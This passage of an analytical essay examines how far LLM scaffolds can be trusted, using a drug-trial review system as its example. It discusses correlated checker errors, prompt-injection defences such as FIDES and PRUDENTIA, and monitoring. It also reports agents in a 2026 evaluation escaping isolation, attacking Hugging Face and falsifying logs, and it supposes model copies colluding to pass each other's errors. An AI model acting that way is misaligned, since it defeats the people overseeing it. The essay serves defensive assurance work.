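The first term, p², is the rate at which independent checkers would both miss an error. The second term is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation ρ times the variance of a single checker's misses, p(1−p). With p = 5 per cent and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6 per cent, roughly ten times the rate for independent checkers. The other checker then catches fewer than half of the errors that one checker misses.

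Calls to the same model can make correlated errors without any contact with each other. Suppose a model checks 100 wrong answers. It always catches 90 of them and has an even chance of catching each of the other ten, perhaps because those ten confuse a standard error with a standard deviation. On average, one run misses 5 per cent of the answers, and two separate runs both miss 2.5 per cent. Their misses therefore have a correlation of 0.47, even though the runs are independent on any particular answer.

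Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how this affects a long chain of checks. Wrong answers that survive the early checks are mostly ones that tend to fool the checker, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. The table shows a case in which half the answers start out wrong, a single check passes all the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and ρ is 0.3.

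| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent (%) | With correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.8 |

Ten checks would leave 18,000 wrong answers in a million, whereas a developer who measured one check and extrapolated would expect six. If the model can never catch some of its errors, extra checks eventually stop helping. If these errors make up 5 per cent of the wrong answers in Han's example, at least one accepted answer in 21 will be wrong, however many checks are run.

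Real checkers also reject some correct answers, which can make a long chain of checks worse than a short one. In one of Han's cases the checker accepts 67 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so a single check helps. But few correct answers pass almost every time, and more of the wrong ones do, so almost all the answers that pass a long enough chain are wrong. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it assumes little more than that some errors are harder to catch than others.

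### When more votes make it worse

Correlated errors make voting less reliable in a similar way. As with the week 12 readings, when the model favours a wrong answer, extra votes make that answer more likely to win, and a few such steps are enough to spoil the result of a long task. Suppose a task of a million steps includes five where the model gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A scaffold that asks once at each step has a 1 per cent chance of getting all five right. If it instead votes as MAKER does, accepting an answer once it leads by ten votes, the chance falls to about one in 700 million.

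According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. More samples can't raise it above that. By a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent votes. This number of *effective votes* can't exceed 1/ρ. The same paper reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for samples from one model. At 0.53, an unlimited number of samples is worth about 1.9 independent votes, and at 0.97, barely more than one.

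### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem with human programmers. In the late 1970s some of them proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The reliability they hoped for depended on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they had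 good reason to trust.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together, and the researchers could reject, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Voting still helped, since a single version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average and a group of three failed on 0.004 per cent. A group of three independent versions with the same average would have failed about 25 times less often than that.

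Supporters of the method blamed student programmers and loose working practices. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, and that one of the critics had taken part in that study. The reply also reports that many of the faults that made versions fail together looked unrelated and sometimes sat in quite different parts of the program. This puzzled the two researchers at first, but the versions had difficulty with the same inputs. Two calls in the trial reviewer could likewise go wrong on the same badly written report for different reasons, and an assessor who only compared their explanations would not see the connection.

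N-version programming was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was when 27 students wrote them.

An agency could measure whether its checkers are independent if it needed only modest reliability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two checkers both miss the same error less than once in 400 errors, it would need to test them on about 1,200 known errors without a joint miss. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need three million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify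 assuming independence at the failure rates expected of life-critical software, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, makes this lesson a rule. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A manufacturer may split a D requirement between two parts, each developed to the less demanding level B, if each part can meet the requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. To show independence, the manufacturer has to look for causes that could disable both parts at once and for ways in which a failure in one could make the other fail. Under the standard, duplicating the same software is generally not enough. An agency that multiplies a 5 per cent miss rate by another 5 per cent in its safety case is splitting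 a requirement in the same way, and with two copies of one model it could not show the required independence.

### How often language models err alike

The agency's obvious remedy is a checker from another company, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On the larger one the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of the excess must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but these shared errors still make the second model a less independent check.

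Models from the same developer, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An agency that buys its checker from a second supplier may therefore get a model that makes many of the same mistakes.

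Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement accurate models would reach by chance. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

They also had nine models judge the answers of others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked a small model from its own family right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the small model scored 41 per cent and Llama 51. In the trial reviewer, a checker could likewise approve a wrong blood pressure figure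 because it would have picked that figure itself.

Panels of different models do little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Because the models' errors were correlated, their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation. People's errors on such questions are also correlated, but by the same calculation human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

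Two other studies allow a comparison between closely related and unrelated models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of them the same model with a different prompt, to check labels for products in online shops. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each correlation, assuming two checkers that each miss 5 per cent of errors.

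| Task and pair | Correlation | Errors both would miss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product labels, same family | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| Product labels, different families | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Estimates, same model | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| Estimates, different models | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| Independent checkers | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because neither task involves finding errors in another model's work and the correlations for estimates describe the size of the errors rather than hits and misses. It suggests that using a checker from another family removes about a third of the joint misses. The studies conflict on whether family matters, since small models from the same family were no more alike in their estimates than other pairs.

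Results from other fields are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, recovered some of the accuracy lost in majority voting, for models that answer questions about images, by letting each family of models settle on an answer before the families voted. This raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points on the questions where the majority was wrong and the best model was right, but these were only 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of all questions.

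### A theory that assumes sound checks

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of when many imperfect agents form a reliable system. The theory is adapted from error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message to record how its parts are related, so that a receiver can fill in missing parts. The paper models a task as a large set of claims, each true or false. Some agents check a single claim, others check whether a group of claims is consistent, and any of them may fail to give a verdict.

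Their example is a four-step proof with an error in step 3. The agents assigned to steps 1 and 2 pass them, but those assigned to steps 3 and 4 give no verdict. Another agent checks steps 1 to 3 together and reports a failure. Since steps 1 and 2 are known to be good, the error must be in step 3, so the network has found it without a verdict from the agent assigned to that step. Another agent checks steps 1 and 4 together and reports a pass, so step 4 is good too. For large networks, the theory predicts what share of the claims will stay unresolved and which small groups of claims will get stuck. A designer can also use it to decide whether to spend money on better checkers or on reducing lost messages.

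All of this assumes that a check may give no verdict but never gives a wrong one. If the agent that works through steps 1 to 3 makes the same mistake as the proof and reports a pass, that pass certifies all three steps under the network's rules, and the other agents will treat the false step as settled. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik explicitly place confident mistakes and correlated failures outside their theory. Their theory suits systems whose checks are proof checkers or test runners. It would suit the part of the trial reviewer that checks whether a quoted sentence occurs in the report, but not the quality grades.

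### What reduces the overlap

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by three other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. In the second pairing, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

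Using a different model therefore helped, though perhaps only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the gap was within the noise. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This is a single-author preprint, and nobody checked its automatic scoring by hand. Song also says the records of Claude's own reviews can't be verified.

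Starting a new session did not significantly improve Claude's reviews of its own work. On a scale that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the reviews scored 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the session where Claude had written the work. A second review in the same session lowered the score to 21.7. Separate calls keep the official's hopes out of the checker's context, but they don't change how the model reads. To catch errors that come from how it reads, the checker needs different evidence. The agency could give it the trial's entry in a public registry, where the investigators recorded the planned number of patients and the planned week of measurement before they had results. A model that misreads a muddled sentence in the report can still notice that the registry gives week 24.

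Ordinary code is a more independent check than any of these because it doesn't share the model's misreadings, but it can check fewer things. It can confirm that the quoted sentence occurs in the report, that the number in the cell occurs in the sentence, and that no trial lost more patients than it enrolled. It can also catch a standard error mislabeled as a standard deviation. In a trial of 100 patients, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so a reported standard deviation of 1.5 mm Hg for the change in blood pressure is almost certainly a standard error. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give the general rule of comparing the outcome with the objective instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

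But a program checks only what it receives. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that got all 42 of its own test cases right and still let errors through, because the model had written the wrong subproblems and its final answer never reached the checker. Even the strictest method in that survey, which uses a formal proof checker for every step, relies on the model to write the statements to be proved. The trial reviewer's code can confirm that a blood pressure reading is in the report, but it can't check whether week 12 was the right week to use.

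People are slower, but their mistakes should overlap less with the model's, provided they read the report before they see the model's answer. The cells to sample are those that every automatic check accepted, since shared errors collect there. If 100 of the 1,000 cells are wrong and two checkers behave as in the first example, with ρ at 0.5, about 2.6 wrong cells will get through. Someone who reads 50 accepted cells has only a 14 per cent chance of finding one, but over 20 reviews she should find about three. That won't clean up any single table, but shared errors repeat, so once she has found one standard error in the wrong column, the developers can write a program that looks for the others in every review.

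The errors she finds also let the agency measure ρ. Han insists that such a test must use errors the model actually made, because a checker can be good at finding other people's mistakes and poor at finding its own. Han cites a study of 14 open models in which 64.5 per cent of a model's own errors survived its self-checks, although it could catch the same errors when they came from outside. Planted errors like Song's may therefore make checkers look better than they are. Once the agency has collected 200 real errors, it can run the checker on all of them twice. If each run misses 20, and 11 of those are the same, then p is 10 per cent, both runs miss 5.5 per cent, and ρ is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.5. If the agency replaces one run with another company's model that also misses 20, and the joint misses drop to five, ρ falls to about 0.17. The difference shows how much using a second supplier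 reduces shared misses. The test covers only ordinary mistakes. Copies of a model that deliberately coordinated to let each other's errors through could do well on it and still fail together later.

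## What a scaffold can guarantee whatever the model does

Such tests measure how a model behaves while someone is testing it. Premise 5, that the parts act only through declared channels, can have firmer support because ordinary software can enforce much of it. If the developers give an extraction call no e-mail tool, it can't send e-mail, however the model behaves and whatever the report contains.

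An assessor should therefore separate the properties she expects from those the scaffold enforces. After reading the records of 50 past reviews, she may expect the blood pressure column to hold readings from week 24, but a model upgrade could make that forecast wrong. If the code rejects every entry in that column that isn't a number between −40 and 20, she knows that the column will hold only such numbers, even after an upgrade.

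| Property of the trial reviewer | What supports it | After a model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| An extraction call can't use the web | The developers gave it no such tool | Still holds |
| Each blood pressure entry is a number from −40 to 20 | Code rejects anything else | Still holds |
| The final call never receives a report | Code builds its request from the table and grades | Still holds |
| Each entry comes from the right week | People checked a sample | Needs a new sample |
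| A low grade means a badly run trial | People tested the quality calls | Needs new tests |

### Instructions hidden in a report

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. A sponsor could, for example, add a line to a trial report asking any AI reader to describe the drug favourably. Some defences train models to ignore such lines or use classifiers to detect them, but these defences only make an attack less likely to work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that defeated a combination of two such defences every time and 12 others with similar ease.

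Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will fool the model. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. One way is to fix the list of actions before the model reads anything untrusted. An assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits in advance to reading the calendar and then writing one e-mail to one address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, but it can still change the e-mail's contents.

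Another of their patterns closely resembles the trial reviewer. A separate call reads each document and returns a tightly constrained answer, and a later step combines the answers. If each call can only return whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice.

The trial reviewer doesn't fully follow this pattern because each extraction answer includes a supporting sentence, which is free text from the report. A quality call reads the sentences from ten trials at once, so a misleading sentence in one report could affect the grades of the other nine. The code that checks whether each quoted sentence occurs in the report wouldn't prevent this, because the misleading sentence does occur there.

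The developers could fix this by giving each quality call a single trial, for 200 calls instead of 20, and by passing the final call only a grade from a list of four. They could still store the reasons for assessors. The final call would then receive only numbers and fixed options from the reports. If the three patient counts run from 0 to 99,999, the comparison group comes from a list of eight, and the blood pressure change has one decimal place, a row of the table can carry at most 62 bits. This is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and the code defines what each bit can mean.

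### Keeping track of where each value came from

The trial reviewer always takes the same steps, but an agent that chooses its steps while it works needs a more flexible defence. Two designs from 2025 build on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. The *planner* reads the user's request and can call tools, but doesn't read untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary code passes values between them.

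In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the request into a program, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. The plan can't depend on anything the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner look at some results but then restricts what it may do next.

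FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann and Ben may read the first document and Ben and Carol may read the second, only Ben may read the summary.

Suppose an official asks the agent to read three new trial reports and alert the safety officer if any of them describes a death.

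1. The planner calls the tool that fetches the reports. The tool labels their text untrusted, so the code stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any report describes a death, and requires a yes or a no. The code stores the answer under another name.
3. The planner looks at the answer. One bit of untrusted information has now reached it.
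4. If the answer is yes, the planner calls the alert tool, with the recipient that the official named.

Before step 4, the code checks the labels against the agency's rules. One rule permits a consequential action only if untrusted text has not influenced the decision to take it. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The agency can make an exception to the first rule for a single yes or no, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. If the planner had read a whole report instead, all its later actions would count as untrusted and the code would block the alert.

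A malicious report therefore can't change the recipient or add an action. It can still make the quarantined model answer "no" when a patient died, so the safety officer hears nothing.

### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. For any run of the system, let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, contain the same public information but different secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also contain the same public information. This means the calls in that run copied no secret into a place where an outsider can read it.

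An outsider may still learn something from which calls the system made. Suppose the agent runs one tool if a confidential report describes a death and a different tool if it doesn't. Anyone who can see which tool ran can tell whether the report describes a death, even though neither tool received any secret text. To prevent this too, the system would have to avoid almost any publicly visible write after reading a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The proof also doesn't cover what someone could infer from the timing of calls or the size of network messages.

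The guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are right and the user, the planner's instructions and the tools are trustworthy. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That gives a clean comparison, but an agency can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to label all outside data as untrusted.

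An agent can follow every rule and still be careless. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without looking at the transaction's description. It had broken no rule, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

Other designs make a model part of the enforcement. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the mechanisms that decide which labels an output should carry in RTBAS include a language model acting as judge. They also note that f-secure has a formal proof, but that its practical version lets untrusted data influence the plan indirectly. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes some systems in which a second model writes the security rules for each request and others in which people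 write them. An assessor should find out which kind she has, because a guarantee that relies on a model's labels or rules depends on how that model behaves.

### Tasks lost and approvals saved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with them on. Before arriving at these counts, the researchers read the runs that the benchmark had scored as successful attacks and discarded some, including attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. Zero successes therefore doesn't mean that every text was correct.

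The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84 to 50 per cent with FIDES, and to 42 per cent when the researchers added the rules to an ordinary agent. Some of the loss is intended, because the rules forbid actions that depend on the content of the data. About 44 per cent of the banking tasks require such actions, as when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The rest of the loss comes from the model, which sometimes confused variable names or looked at data it didn't need. FIDES did better with o1, a model that reasons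 at length before it answers, completing 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion in earlier designs, including CaMeL, at up to 30 per cent, but argue that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair. That agent completes more tasks only if it may act without asking anyone, whereas real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions. They therefore counted the approvals each agent would need and the tasks it could finish without any. Their design, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the rules and requires it to explain why it needs to look at hidden data. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so if an untrusted e-mail lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten.

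These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed, with approvals (%) | Tasks completed without any approval (%) | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 72.3 | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, asks only when a rule blocks it | 72.3 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9 | 57.1 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0 | 72.7 | 7.3 |

On this measure the rules save work, but the advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA finished 42.5 per cent of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3 per cent for FIDES. The comparison also assumes that people giving approvals always notice an attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, which is a good reason to want fewer requests.

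On a second benchmark, the agent has to comment on or upvote a post. Hidden instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks in every comparison, because the instructions that confused the ordinary agent never reached its planner. The right steps in these tasks don't depend on what the posts contain. The same is true of the trial reviewer, whose developers fixed every step in advance, so the agency should lose little by enforcing such rules.

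### Safe messages over an untrusted link

Factories had a similar problem before language models. An emergency stop button may have to send its signal over the same network as ordinary traffic, through equipment that nobody has certified as safe. Under the *black channel* principle, engineers leave the network as it is and put all the safety checks in the devices at either end. According to iTeh's *IEC 61784-3:2021*, the international standard for such messages applies the safety measures end to end, independently of the channel.

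The sender calculates a short code, called a checksum, from each message, and the receiving device can use it to detect whether the message has changed on the way. The device also uses a timer to detect overdue messages. After several bad checksums in a row or a loss of contact, the timer runs out and the device goes into a safe state, as Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* explains for one widely used protocol. For a machine, this usually means stopping.

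This leaves an assessor with less to assess. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, says that the black channel needs no additional safety assessment. *White channel and black channel*, from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, says that engineers should still check that the channel meets a minimum quality. Quality matters because a 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, so if a channel corrupts a thousand times as many messages, a thousand times as many errors get through.

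A scaffold applies the same principle when it treats a model as untrusted and checks its output. This works well for the trial reviewer's quoted sentences, because the model only has to copy them and the code can compare them with the original. It also works for actions, because the code can check each one against a list.

The principle fails for the model's judgements. A checksum can show whether a network delivered a message unchanged because the sender knows what the message was. A model produces something new, so nobody has a correct version to calculate a checksum from. The relevant standards also list the possible transmission errors, according to INCIBE, but no standard lists all the ways a model can misread a trial report.

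Stopping is also less safe for a review than for a machine. If the code rejects a badly formatted answer and leaves the row blank, the review goes ahead without that trial. If small, badly written reports are both harder to extract data from and less favourable to the drug, leaving them out will make the drug look better. The code should therefore count the blank rows, and the agency should decide in advance how many are too many to draw any conclusion.

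### A wrong dose in the right format

Suppose the agency adds a sixth question, about the daily dose in milligrams. One trial tested 5 mg and 50 mg, and its report gives the results for both doses in the same sentence. The model takes the blood pressure change from the 5 mg group but enters the dose as 50. The code checks that the entry is a number, is in the permitted range, and occurs in the quoted sentence. Every check passes, and the table now shows a 50 mg dose with the effect of a 5 mg one.

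No rule about channels, labels or types can prevent this. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their own design can't rule out hallucinations or misreadings, and so can replace human approval only where that approval serves as a security measure. The scaffold can still limit the damage from one wrong entry by leaving the decisive step to ordinary code.

Wahde and Virgolin (2021), in *The five Is*, recommend that conversational systems use opaque models to interpret a question and phrase the answer, but not to take part in the decision in between. In their example, a system finds the second largest city in France by listing the French cities, sorting them by population in ascending order, and taking the second. These steps actually find the second smallest city. Anyone who reads them can find the mistake and correct it by changing "ascending" to "descending", but nobody could do this for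 the same mistake inside a language model. Wahde and Virgolin admit that it is far from clear whether such systems can perform as well as opaque ones.

The trial reviewer could leave the decisive step to the short program that averages the blood pressure changes. If the program counts all 200 trials equally and every entry lies between −40 and 20 mm Hg, one false entry can move the average by at most 60/200, or 0.3 mm Hg. This limit holds whatever the model did, even if the author of a report deliberately deceived it.

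The bound no longer holds if the program weights trials by their number of patients, because the model extracts those numbers too. If 199 trials have 100 patients each and a false entry gives a 200th trial 99,999, that trial gets 83 per cent of the weight. The developers could cap the weights or take the patient numbers from a public registry. They could also use the unweighted median, which one false entry can shift by only one place in the sorted list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly suggest combining answers with operations that tolerate tampering with individual inputs.

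These measures limit the effect of one false entry, but an error the model makes in every report still shifts the average by its full amount.

### When nobody had secured the isolation

A scaffold guarantees a property only if its enforcement works. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found an undeclared channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in about five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

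METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, so testing one agent by itself would have underestimated what the system could do. Measuring opaque serial depth would not have revealed this either, because the agents communicated in text, which counts as readable.

The agents' own records showed what they were doing, but there were over a thousand records, each extremely long. The agents had also falsified some entries, though only on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small part of the activity, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR's figures are therefore approximate, but nobody disputes that the isolation failed.

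The trial reviewer's calls have far fewer opportunities to pass information to each other. They have no tools or shared files, so the only route between them that the developers control is the developers' own code. The developers don't control the provider's servers, and hidden state like that in OpenAI's test harness for Astra would give the calls a channel the agency never declared.

The developers can look for such channels by listing everything that two calls can both reach and removing what the task doesn't need. They can then put a different random code word in each of the 200 reports and search every other call's request and answer for it. A match proves a leak, but finding none proves much less, because a call might pass something on without repeating the code word. The developers should therefore repeat the search whenever the provider or the model changes. The scaffold should also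 write the record itself, in a place that no call can edit.

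## How much of the record people can read

A record that no call can edit gives assurance only if someone reads enough of it to notice what is wrong. Premise 6 is that someone can do this, and its plausibility depends first on how much there is to read.

The table gives the time one person would need if she read 240 words a minute and spent three minutes finding each number in a trial report and comparing it with the answer, 30 seconds on each message between agents, and ten seconds on each move in the Towers of Hanoi.

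| What she reads | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All the trial reviewer's answers | 204,200 words | 14 |
| The extraction answers, checked against the reports | 1,000 answers | 50 |
| The reasoning behind those answers, if the scaffold stores it | 3 million words | 208 |
| The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 | 70,000 messages | 580 |
| MAKER's answers, at three per move | 3.1 million answers | 8,700 |

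The agency could do the work in the first row for every review, but the work in the second row only occasionally. Reading all 200 reports in full, at 5,000 words each, would take about 70 hours. So a person who checks every cell has done most of the work the system was supposed to save.

MAKER's 8,700 hours are about five years of full-time work, but nobody has to do it because a short program can check every move against the rules of the puzzle. No such program could tell whether one of the July messages was harmless or part of an attack, so the length of a record matters less than how much of it only a person can judge.

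### Readable rows, incomprehensible table

Anyone can follow a single row of the trial reviewer's table. But to find trials that their sponsors published twice, a reader has to compare every row with every other, and 200 rows make 19,900 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, that takes about 55 hours. A program that sorts the trials by number of patients would quickly put most duplicates next to each other, but someone first has to think to check for duplicates.

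Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. One of their examples is a decision tree, a model that reaches its prediction through a series of questions about the case. A tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million end points. A person can follow one patient through the 20 questions but can't take in the whole tree, even though all of it is visible. On their account, understanding also requires reasoning about what is visible, which depends on what the person already knows.

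This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It relies on older findings, such as George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. It also cites a study in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the variable in the first question as the most important, though it may not be. These findings concern people and single models, so they show that a readable structure can mislead, but not how often a scaffold's record would.

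Sokol and Vogt also point out that a person with a particular question can ignore most of a large tree. Similarly, someone who doubts one sentence in the trial reviewer's conclusion needs to read only the column behind it. But no part of the record shows whether the review has left anything out.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explanations of single components can't account for a failed *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps in a run. An agent that misreads its surroundings at step 1 may reason from the mistake at step 3, choose the wrong tool at step 5 and fail only at step 8. An explanation of step 8 would then describe a sensible response to bad information. Explanations of different components also come in forms that can't be combined, such as highlighted image regions for one and a log of actions for another.

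Zhu and colleagues offer this as a conceptual argument. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for it in *From Features to Actions*. They tested attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output. For single predictions, the methods ranked the inputs consistently (a rank correlation of 0.86), but they couldn't reliably diagnose why an agent's run had failed. Scoring the written trace against a list of criteria did locate the breakdowns. Agents had lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Hard tasks might cause both problems, so the figure doesn't prove that losing track caused the failures.

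The trial reviewer is an easier case than the agents in these two papers because its data move through three stages and never loop back. A reader will have more trouble when an error is spread across many cells, as when 60 of the 200 blood pressure figures are each slightly wrong in the drug's favour.

### What happens when people review long AI work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

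In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 had a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the log's count of three items in the shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

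The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the list. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked sensible. Scaffolds could mislead readers in the same way, since three tidy stages look sensible even when the model calls within them produce errors.

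In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace, with links to the relevant passages, and compared this version with the ordinary display. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
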